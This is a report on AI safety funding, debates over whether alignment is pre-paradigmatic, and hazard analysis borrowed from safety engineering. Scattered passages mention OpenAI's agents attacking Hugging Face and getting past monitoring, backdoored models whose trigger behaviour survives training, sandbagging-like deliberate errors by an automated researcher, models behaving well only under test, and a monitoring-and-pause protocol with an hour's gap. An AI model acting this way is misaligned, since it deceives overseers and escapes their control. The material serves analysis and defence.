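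This partly supports Weiss-Blatt's criticism. A hundred organisations that depend on one donor should not be counted as a hundred independent supporters of a policy. Even if each holds its views sincerely, their agreement may partly reflect whom the donor chose to fund. But shared funding does not show that the donor dictates their conclusions, and many of the researchers were worried about AI before Coefficient became a large funder.

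The couple gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India put the Anthropic stake at about $500 million in November 2025, by which time they had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Manifund reports that when Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it now also donates its equity to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. These arrangements remove most of the personal profit motive. However, if the Anthropic stake funds future grants, the budget for studying the dangers of AI will depend partly on the success of a company that builds it.

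Government funding would reduce the field's dependence on philanthropy, but it has been slow to arrive. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood and similar organisations clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and that government institutes had struggled to keep staff. Redwood, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Stock market listings of AI companies may soon create many new donors, but Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for their money, so the field could still depend on the decisions of very few grantmakers.

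## Whether a small field can use much more money

Donors expected to more than triple their AI safety grants in 2026, and the stock market listings of AI companies could bring in much more, though most of the new money is for other causes or not yet available. Some economists think society should spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety, but a field of roughly a thousand people could not use anywhere near that much soon.

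### How much it would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which American government agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's annual GDP per person of $85,000. Jones assumes that people care only about their own lives, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the cost by spending 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year.

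Those figures assume that money can remove the whole risk. To allow for how far money lowers it, Jones uses a short formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income people spend on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With a risk of 1 per cent and an elasticity of 0.01, s is about 1.8 per cent. Jones calls that elasticity plausible but has no measurement to support it.

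His full model divides the risk into a part that money can remove and a part it can't. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent over a decade and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. The table shows the best level of spending in the baseline and when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
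|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. But in 33.1 per cent of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

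These shares look too high even under Jones's assumptions. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and remove a quarter of a 1 per cent risk. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Spending in the model covers a ten-year period, but Jones enters the value of a life as 180 years of consumption, when it should be 18 ten-year periods. With that change, the short formula gives about 0.18 per cent of income a year, and the baseline gives no spending.

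With the corrected units and the same assumptions about effectiveness, spending is still justified if the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Even 0.18 per cent of American GDP is about $50 billion a year, nearly 30 times what donors worldwide expected to give in 2026.

Other economic models have similar weaknesses. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even with a risk of about 1 per cent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its annual consumption to avoid catastrophe, but they assume that the payment removes the risk completely. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not examine its incentives to help or harm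 them. If such a system would often have reason to help, the starting risk is lower. Even in Jones's uncorrected model, a risk of 0.1 per cent justifies no spending.

In one extension of Jones's model, people divide their income between their own consumption, AI safety and saving strangers' lives. The model estimates how much they care about strangers from foreign aid budgets. Reducing extinction risk also protects strangers, so even this modest concern raises the share for AI safety from 1.8 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the 1.8 per cent is ten times too high, the 4 per cent probably is too.

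For a field that spends a few billion dollars a year, the more useful question is how much the next billion must reduce the risk of extinction. At $10 million per life, $1 billion is worth spending if it saves 100 American lives on average, which means reducing the risk by about 3 in 10 million. That requirement is low, though nobody could measure so small a change. It is much higher for donors who would otherwise support global health, because the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, or about 200,000 lives for $1 billion. To save that many of the world's 8 billion people on average, $1 billion of AI safety spending would have to reduce the risk by 1 in 40,000. Jones's argument therefore suits governments better than donors choosing between charities.

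Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19, during which the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He admits this may not have been the right amount. A country can take on a loss like that within weeks, because closing shops and offices takes little preparation. Slowing AI development would also reduce output, but it wouldn't require thousands of new researchers, as a research budget of the same size would.

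### The new money

Most of the new money would come from shares in two companies. The first, Anthropic, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price was $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would be worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press story published by WFTV.

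Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a separate Public Benefit Fund. Subject to stockholder approval, the fund would get 5 per cent of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price. The board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that about 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares are meant for public purposes, including the founders' pledge and a scheme that matches employees' donations.

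The OpenAI Foundation holds 26 per cent of OpenAI. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the stake at about $220 billion. Five months later, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued it at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion and probably relies on an older valuation. The foundation has committed $25 billion, but in 2025 it hadn't said how quickly it would spend the money (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits*, 2025).

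Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, used stakes and pledges like these to estimate how much giving might increase. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) reports her range as $37 billion to $100 billion a year. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) would not rely on those numbers because of the record of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, but he still expects a lot of new money.

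These sums cover every cause, including global health, poverty and animal welfare. If AI safety received 5 per cent of Ransohoff's lower figure, it would get $1.85 billion a year, about as much as donors expected to give to the field in 2026. It could also receive much less, and outside safety researchers may get nothing from Anthropic's new fund. Anthropic says that its safety research will stay inside the company because it also has commercial value. Its examples for the fund are large donations to traditional non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers affected by AI.

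The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion also covers health research. The foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across several programmes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years. The first $100 million in its largest health programme went to life sciences and curing diseases, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. Only part of the later AI resilience programme is for what OpenAI calls AI model safety, which covers independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

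Many Anthropic employees must also wait before they can sell or donate most of their shares. Mint reports that they could sell 10 per cent on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, they must fix the number of shares, price and date of any sale in advance, and many must then wait at least 60 days. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives the schedule in the prospectus, which covers employees and some other shareholders. The table converts the schedule to calendar dates, assuming the prospectus is dated 18 November, the day Anthropic set its price.

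| Earliest date of sale | Maximum number of shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 316 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 299 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 299 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 349 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 349 million |
| After the annual results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |
| After the first-quarter results for 2027, or about 17 May if earlier | 3 billion |

These are upper limits from before Anthropic enlarged the offering, and the schedule also has smaller releases between the last two and after them. Most employees' money is therefore unlikely to reach charities before spring 2027.

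The money could take much longer to reach charities. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give them a tax deduction immediately and let them choose the charities later. American law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5 per cent of their assets every year but sets no such minimum for donor-advised funds (opinion piece in Fortune, 2026). If the founders put their $112 billion into foundations that paid only the minimum, charities would get $5.6 billion a year, whereas donor-advised funds might pay out nothing for years.

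### What limits spending

Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money a field can spend well in a given time. *The Absorption Problem*, an essay about charities in general, argues that most of them cannot credibly promise to use much more money well and quickly. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* predicts that the money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it, and reports that Ransohoff compared it with the budgets of 100 GiveWells (GiveWell directs donations to highly effective charities).

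Another opinion piece, in Fortune (2026), disagrees. It notes that 1.8 million American non-profits already spend about $600 billion in donations a year and don't need new infrastructure. Another $37 billion would increase that by only 6 per cent. But spare capacity at a food bank doesn't help AI safety, which needs people with specialised skills.

Even a charity that gives away cash has to prepare for rapid growth. GiveDirectly, which sends money to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months looking for obstacles to such growth, according to the Associated Press. One was the supply of phones, which cost about $15 each, and the charity has raised money to increase that supply. The main shortages in AI safety are harder to fix because they involve experienced people.

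Experienced supervisors are probably the hardest to find. Someone who can write code and run experiments may still need years of practice to choose a useful question or notice that a promising result is an error. If the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish safety fellowships in 2026 came in three equal groups, and each supervisor took four fellows, the programs would need about 170 to 210 supervisors at a time. That is about a third of the technical staff in McAleese's count, and many of those staff are new to research.

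Training programmes such as MATS increase the number of junior researchers, but they don't create an equal number of jobs. At McAleese's growth rate, the field adds only about one technical post for every 17 fellows, though not all fellows will want one. If a donor doubled only the number of fellowships, many of the extra fellows would compete for the same jobs. Those who failed to get one might use their skills in capability work, where companies hire far more people.

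A donor who wants more full-time researchers might do better to pay for the later stages. A grant could free an experienced researcher from fundraising and administration, or bring in someone from another field who has already run a laboratory. Long contracts would also help junior researchers stay until they can supervise others. But these measures take years to work, and some move skilled people away from other useful research.

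The field also needs founders. McAleese's growth rate for technical organisations implies about 17 new ones a year. If each had nine people, close to the average, and cost $515,000 per person, they would add about $80 million a year in spending. By contrast, Redwood Research's latest recommended funding comes to about $35 million a year. Spending another $1 billion a year on new organisations of Redwood's size would require nearly 30 of them, each with a founder able to hire and manage a large staff.

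Compute is easier to buy. If donors gave each of the roughly 600 technical staff in McAleese's count another $1 million a year for compute, they would spend about $600 million a year without hiring anyone. How much of it would be useful depends on the work. Training many versions of a model to study deception could use a large budget, while theoretical work might need almost none. Donors can't buy access to the most advanced models in the same way, because the companies decide who may study them and on what terms. OpenAI's agreement with four outside research organisations is useful for that reason, but a donor can't simply pay to have a fifth organisation included.

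These limits matter less if bad grants only waste money. At $10 million per life, a grant programme that wasted half its budget would still be worthwhile if $1 billion reduced the risk by 3 in 10 million. But bad grants can also do harm, for example by taking good supervisors away from stronger projects or by training people who then work on capabilities. And because each extra dollar does less as a field grows, a donor may do better by saving some money for later, unless powerful systems are likely to arrive first.

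### Depending on the companies under examination

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) warns that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood's investigation of OpenAI's agents, which Coefficient Giving's money made possible. Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

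A fall in share prices could leave safety organisations without money they had planned to spend. It could also slow capability work by making it harder for companies to pay for data centres, which might reduce the need for safety research. But existing models would remain in use, and a company short of money might cut its own safety work first, so outside researchers could lose their funding when they were most needed.

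Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares early and making grants in cash for several years. They could also give an organisation an endowment, but one that paid $35 million a year at a 4 per cent withdrawal rate would need $875 million. Many Anthropic shareholders can't yet sell freely. The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints OpenAI's board, may not want to give up shares that add to its influence over the company.

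Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. A researcher whose funding comes from Anthropic shares may hesitate to recommend a long pause in AI development, even if the donor asks for nothing, because a pause would probably lower the shares' value. The conflict would be especially clear if Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund paid people to examine Anthropic's models, since the company will own the fund outright.

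A larger number of donors would help. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said in a public discussion in July 2026 that he did not expect his organisation to be overwhelmingly dominant. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expects medium-sized donors to matter a great deal to animal charities. If the same happened in AI safety, a researcher rejected by one donor could try many others. But hundreds of Anthropic employees would still hold shares in the same company, so they would all have less to give if the share price fell, and they might share some loyalties.

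Research funded by AI companies' shareholders can still be useful. Other researchers can check published experiments whoever paid for them, and many of the donors were worried about AI before their shares were valuable. The risk of bias is greater for confidential assessments, where outsiders can't repeat the tests, and for recommendations about whether a company should be allowed to continue. Government money would be most valuable for these two kinds of work.

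### Whether AI systems could supply the labour

AI systems may eventually do much of the research that the field lacks people for. Jones notes that a system significantly better than people at most tasks could be scaled up just by adding computers. Money could then buy research labour almost as easily as it buys compute, so the field could use far more funding. This was the idea behind OpenAI's Superalignment team.

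Partial automation would help less. If AI systems did 80 per cent of the work on each project almost instantly, and people still had to choose the questions and check the results, a team could finish at most five times as many projects. Experienced researchers would also have to do all of the remaining work. If they were already the main shortage, automating the junior work would worsen that shortage.

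Results are especially hard to check in alignment research. A programmer can test whether new code works, but there may be no such test for whether a training method will keep a more powerful system safe. An automated researcher could produce a convincing argument with a subtle mistake, and a misaligned one might make the mistake deliberately. People would therefore need to check an automated researcher's most important results carefully, at least until they had good reason to trust it.

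Capability researchers would benefit from the same automation, because both kinds of research involve writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. They may benefit more than safety researchers, because capability work often has a clear score to improve, such as performance on a set of test questions, and an AI system can try many changes and keep the ones that raise it. AI companies can also use their newest models before anyone else. If automation made everyone five times as productive, the ratio of 600 technical safety staff to 10,000 frontier researchers would still be about 1 to 17.

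If AI systems did nearly all the research, the ratio would depend mostly on how the companies divided their compute. In Gan's illustrative company, safety research gets a tenth as much compute as capability research, which would be better than 1 to 17. But OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. If capability research got 50 per cent, as in Gan's example, the ratio would be between 1 to 25 and 1 to 50. Donors could buy compute for outside researchers, but the companies could buy much more. On the other hand, a company could move thousands of automated researchers from capability to safety in a day, without recruiting or training anyone.

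## The claim that AI safety lacks settled methods of its own

A field can most easily use new money and researchers when it has methods newcomers can learn. Many alignment researchers say their field doesn't have such methods yet. They call it "pre-paradigmatic", a word that goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

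### Kuhn's account

Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science* defines paradigms as accepted examples of actual scientific practice that combine law, theory, application and instruments. Newton's *Opticks* was one. A paradigm has to be impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches, and it must leave them plenty of problems to solve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, it then suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging a solution.

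Before Newton, students of light had nothing like this. One school held that light was made of particles given off by objects, another that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third explained it as an interaction between the medium and something the eye sent out. Each school concentrated on the observations its own theory explained best. Writers had no shared beliefs to start from, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and they often argued with other schools as much as they studied nature.

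In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as leading experimenters. Without a shared theory for judging which facts mattered, people collected whatever was easy to find. Kuhn notes that early accounts hardly ever mention that chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod then bounces off it. Observers thought the bounce was mechanical, and researchers did not generally recognise it as electrical repulsion until later.

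One school thought that electricity was a fluid, so several of its members tried to bottle it, and in the 1740s at least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar, which stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar then won most other researchers over to this school, and the profession ignored those who kept to the older views, although Franklin's theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

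Newton drew on concepts and techniques from the older schools of optics, so their work was not all wasted. But a field in this state spends much of its effort arguing over fundamentals and developing theories that later researchers drop. Doubling the number of researchers might therefore produce more schools without much more progress.

Kuhn admitted that his division between the periods before and after a science has a paradigm was too schematic, because each early school already follows something much like a paradigm. Some alignment researchers also distrust his account because they know of little evidence for it beyond the case studies in his book.

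### What the label means for alignment

Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* defines a pre-paradigmatic field as one whose researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. It adds that people in the field do agree on a cluster of problems, and that much of its own research therefore consists of looking for definitions. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2021 that the first step of his plan was to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency".

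Adam Shimi, who has written several essays on how alignment researchers come to know things, says one practical sign of the problem is that readers of an alignment post often have to guess its significance from the author's name and school. He contrasts this with complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computation needs. Results there are usually of a few familiar kinds, such as an algorithm or a lower bound, and anyone trained in the field can judge a paper's value without knowing who wrote it.

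The schools also disagree about what the problem is. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have largely overlooked law as a source of rules and methods. Advocates of "positive alignment" want AI systems to promote human flourishing, and propose design principles that encourage disagreement and let communities adapt systems to their own needs. Others treat alignment as a continuing task for institutions, which must decide how to set a system's objectives and how the people it affects can contest them. A model that follows the law perfectly could satisfy the first group without satisfying the other two.

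The label suits some parts of the field better than others. Alex and Elizabeth, in *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, point out that agent foundations is more like mathematics than science, so it is unclear what a paradigm would be there. It might just be a set of methods that people agree work for solving problems. Kuhn's account seems to fit interpretability better, because interpretability researchers have real models to examine.

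Kuhn also distinguishes the sciences from medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a need outside the profession. He says that specialist journals and societies in the sciences have usually appeared when a group accepted its first paradigm, but he does not claim this for the other three fields. Alignment also exists to meet an outside need, so its institutes, fellowships and roughly a thousand conference papers in 2026 are poor evidence that it has found a paradigm.

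### Why the usual checks may be missing

In 2021, Shimi thought that the field's youth only partly explained the difficulty. He compared alignment to finding a cure for a disease that has not appeared yet, when doctors cannot collect data about it or try drugs on patients.

According to Shimi, scientists check an idea by building a model, deriving a prediction and comparing it with what they observe. Engineers often start before they understand a problem. They build the best solution they can think of, see how it fails and try again. But the AI that alignment researchers wanted to make safe, at or above human level, did not exist when Shimi wrote, so they could not observe it or try a solution on it. Once it did exist, they might get only one chance to apply a solution. They could experiment on existing models and toy problems, but they would then have to argue that the results would carry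 over to the more advanced AI.

Shimi concluded that methods from science and engineering lose their usual priority in alignment, though he did not want researchers to abandon them. He thought researchers should use every way of gaining knowledge they can find, and say which one they are using. If they don't say, critics may dismiss a theoretical argument merely because it is not an experiment, or accept an experiment without asking whether it applies to future systems.

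His own examples come from theoretical computer science. One concerns the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Alex Turner and colleagues turned a version of this claim into theorems. Roughly, they take a goal, shuffle the rewards it assigns to different situations, and count how many of the resulting goals have a best plan that includes the subgoal. Suppose a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only 6 of them give shutting down the highest reward, so staying on is best in three-quarters of the cases.

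Shimi sees a parallel in the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as dividing limited resources. It is fast in practice, although some inputs would make it take exponentially long. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad inputs are so isolated that a small random change usually turns one into an easy input. In Turner's theorems, the isolated cases are the goals that give a system no reason to seek power, and a developer who aims for one may well miss it through a slight error. The parallel also shows that the argument could fail if developers choose goals from a much smaller set in which harmless ones are common, since the theorems do not cover how developers choose.

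Another example is Goodhart's law: when people try hard to maximise a measure that stands in for what they want, the measure tends to stop reflecting what they want. If someone wears a pair of shoes only for running, putting them on is a good sign of exercise, until that person tries to maximise how often they put them on. Some people object that human values change, so there is no fixed goal to miss. Shimi replies that if a fixed target is already hard to hit, a moving one should be at least as hard. He accepts that this is debatable. One reason for doubt is that an AI system might influence what people want and so bring the target closer to its own behaviour, though few people would consider that a success.

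His last example is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly competent system could have almost any goal. It counters the hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what people meant and do it, because a system can understand an intention without acting on it. The thesis rules out arguments for safety that rely on competence alone, even if some goals require a minimum of intelligence. Complexity theorists have similar results about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Those results leave the question open but prove that certain kinds of proof cannot settle it.

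Arguments like these can show which hopes are unfounded, but they are much less useful for estimating how likely a particular training method is to produce a dangerous system. That requires examining the systems the method produces.

### What the history of science can offer

Eleni Angelou, who works in the philosophy of science, agrees that AI safety is pre-paradigmatic but suspects it is less unusual than people in the field believe. In *There is no royal road to alignment*, she argues that people working on a problem tend to think it is unique, and that theory came before observation for most of the history of science.

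Shimi has also compared alignment to archaeology, whose researchers cannot rerun the past. Angelou answers that archaeologists still agree on how to study their subject and would hardly call themselves fundamentally confused. So a lack of experiments can't fully explain the confusion in alignment. Early astronomers couldn't experiment on planets either, yet Kuhn dates astronomy's first firm paradigm to prehistory. But astronomers could see the planets and archaeologists can dig up remains, while alignment researchers in 2021 had no superhuman system to observe.

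Angelou finds a closer match in alchemy. The alchemists shared aims but were confused about their methods, and they were looking for things nobody had ever made. She suggests that alignment may need its own version of phlogiston theory, which held that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. The theory was wrong, but it gave chemists something definite to work on until they found that oxygen explained burning better. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon as saying that people reach the truth more easily from error than from confusion.

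In a seminar paper, Angelou goes further and argues that researchers must reach normal science to solve the alignment problem. They would then have agreed problems, standards for solutions, and a common training for students. She concedes that history shows no set way to get there. When she asked people how to speed up research, the best and most obvious answer was to build more models and test them.

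A field can also settle on a paradigm too early. In a discussion of Shimi's work, one reader warned that people who force a young and confused field into a paradigm bring in bad assumptions, constrain the problem in the wrong way and neglect what matters. Shimi also worried that moving to a better paradigm takes decades at best, which would be too slow if powerful systems arrived soon. Other readers doubted that anyone thought the field should rush, and Shimi said he had met that view only in private conversation. Angelou's later paper comes fairly close to it.

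Shimi proposed instead asking what kind of AI each piece of work assumes people will build, what it means by good behaviour, and how it proposes to get that behaviour from that AI. Two researchers could then agree on one answer and differ on another without joining the same school. *No one size fit all epistemic strategy* objects more generally to Kuhn's picture of a mature science with a single paradigm, on the grounds that many scientific advances depended on a variety of approaches. Variety also helps if there is only one chance to get alignment right, because a mistaken assumption is less likely to have spread to every group.

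### Empirical work with shared methods

Some alignment research may already be more settled than this claim implies. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that at least some strands of the empirical work are unified and distinctive enough for philosophers of science to study. Researchers in these strands investigate a common set of techniques, make general causal claims, and build on each other's results.

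His examples support this. In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the first model then learns to produce answers that score well. Researchers later replaced much of the human ranking with the judgements of an AI model that follows written principles. Others asked whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model, and found that GPT-4, trained on feedback from the much weaker GPT-2, could outperform its supervisor under some conditions. Another team trained models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger, and found that RLHF and two other standard methods, even in combination, sometimes failed to remove the behaviour.

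RLHF comes close to a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, since it gave researchers both new puzzles and tools for solving them. But Dung's study leaves out mathematical and conceptual research, which is often what people have in mind when they call the field pre-paradigmatic. He also thinks it is unclear whether empirical alignment research has a single subject matter. The line between alignment and capability is blurred, and nobody knows how well methods for current systems will work on superhuman ones.

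Researchers share techniques, but the standard for success is less settled, because calling a model aligned is partly a judgement that its behaviour is good. In Dung's example, users may give a long, nuanced answer a low rating because it takes effort to read, even if it would help them more than a simple one. If helpfulness means real benefit to the user, RLHF then works less well than the ratings suggest. Researchers can avoid this dispute by letting raters decide what is helpful, but that is also a choice about values, and researchers seldom present it as one.

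Agreeing on general principles doesn't give AI safety settled methods. One well-known set of principles requires AI systems to be robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical. Dung finds it too broad to reveal what people disagree about. Kuhn's account suggests that such lists achieve little because researchers first unite around a concrete achievement and only later extract rules from it.

### How far Shimi's premise still holds

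In 2021, Shimi could say that the technology did not exist. Since then, outside researchers have helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and OpenAI has introduced monitoring that it can improve whenever an agent gets past it. Shimi thought alignment lacked this kind of ordinary engineering. Researchers also no longer need analogies to show that present-day agents may go beyond what their developers intended.

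AI safety still lacks settled methods for systems much more capable than today's. A safeguard that stops current agents could fail against one that understands the safeguard better than its designers do, and nobody can test this yet. The experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for such a test, because people could check GPT-4's answers but might be unable to check a superhuman system's.

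Because new models come out often, researchers could also publish predictions before each release of which safety methods will still work on the new model, then test those predictions. If the predictions held for several generations, researchers would have some reason to trust the next ones, but less if models learned to recognise tests and behaved well only during them. And if a method failed for the first time on a very powerful system, researchers might have no chance to correct the failure.

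### Agreement in a small field

Researchers in a small field have fewer ways to find out whether an agreement is sound, though they don't necessarily agree too readily. Electricity had few leading experimenters before Franklin, and nearly every one had a different theory.

Suppose a topic has 12 specialists in three groups of four. A paper from one group has at most eight expert reviewers in the other two, and some of them may be competing with that group for the same grant. If all 12 spent a tenth of their time repeating each other's experiments, the total would be little more than one person's full-time work. Some topics, such as control and model organisms, may be about this small, judging by how few conference papers are written on them.

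Dependence on a few funders adds to the problem. If Coefficient Giving favours one approach, that approach can gain students, jobs and papers before it has solved anything its rivals consider a problem. AI companies have a similar influence. Their researchers did much of the work on RLHF and the experiments that followed, so some of the unity Dung sees may exist because these companies had the models and the compute.

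One alignment researcher has suggested a way to tell real progress from the success of a single school. Kuhn wrote that a paradigm wins by solving a few problems that everyone in the field already considers urgent. The researcher divides people working on alignment into five clusters by approach, and proposes working on problems that people in each cluster consider important. A result that impressed only its own cluster would fail this test, even if it led to many more papers.

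More people would make reviews and replications easier, but their effect on the field's methods depends on where they come from. Many of the newer researchers publishing safety papers probably work in machine learning outside the field's own organisations, so they can check results without depending on the same donors. They also bring their own standard for a good result, which is often a higher score on an automated test. If they outnumber other safety researchers, their methods could become standard before anyone has shown that those methods work for the systems safety researchers worry about most.

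## Borrowing from safety engineering

AI safety researchers may not need to wait for a paradigm of their own, because engineers have spent decades working out how to prevent accidents with aircraft, reactors and medical machines. Researchers and AI companies have begun to borrow two of the engineers' methods. One is a form of hazard analysis, used to find dangers before they cause harm. The other is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

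### Hazard analysis

System safety is the engineering discipline that treats accidents as failures of control in a whole system of people and machines. An accident can happen even if every part works as intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. Its developers used each patient's healthcare costs to represent how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less than others on equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Nothing in the model had broken, and the developers missed the problem even though they had worried about bias.

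Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for problems of this kind. The *STPA Handbook*, which she wrote with John Thomas in 2018, divides the method into four steps. In the first, analysts identify the losses and hazards they want to prevent. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. This distinction lets engineers concentrate on what they can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material.

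Suppose an online shop lets a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, update its website. The owners want to avoid leaks of customers' private data, so one hazard is that the website runs software that exposes the data. Under the handbook's rules, "the agent makes a mistake" is a cause, not a hazard. Analysts who started from it might overlook other causes, such as an engineer releasing faulty code by hand. Once the analysts have identified the hazard, they invert it into the constraint that the website must never run software that exposes private data.

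Next, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The shop's managers set the rules for releases, and its engineers give the agent tasks and permissions. The agent sends its code to a release program, which puts it on the website. Test results and error reports go back to the agent and the engineers. The diagram should also include the company that trained the model, because a model update could change how the agent behaves.

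The third step is to check each command in the diagram for ways it could lead to a hazard. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four kinds of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the coding agent.

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | The agent leaves an update in place after error reports show that it exposes addresses |
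| The controller gives an unsafe command | The agent releases code that copies customers' data to a public page |
| The controller gives a safe command too early or too late | The agent releases a new payment page before the tests have finished |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The agent stops encrypting customer records halfway through |

*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI, describes each unsafe action in five parts: the controller, the command, how the command goes wrong, the circumstances, and the resulting hazard. The circumstances are especially important for a coding agent. A release command that is harmless after thorough tests can be dangerous without them, so testers who examined only the model could miss the danger.

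Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. Thomas notes that accidents often occur because a controller has an incorrect picture of what it controls. For example, the agent might release untested code because it has read the test report for an earlier version. A human reviewer with 60 releases to approve in a day might stop reading them. The agent could also correctly order the withdrawal of a bad update, but the release program might not carry it out.

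One remedy would be for the release program to reject any update whose test report doesn't match the code. Safeguards can cause problems too, so the analysts would then repeat the process with the new control included, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends. The paper gives the example of a check on a model's output that suppresses correct answers.

None of these causes requires a malicious model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) emphasises that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create hazards.

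AI companies can analyse their own controls in the same way. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set time limits for raising and acting on alerts from its monitoring system, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause could therefore come an hour after the concern first arises, so an analyst would ask what a fast agent could do in that hour.

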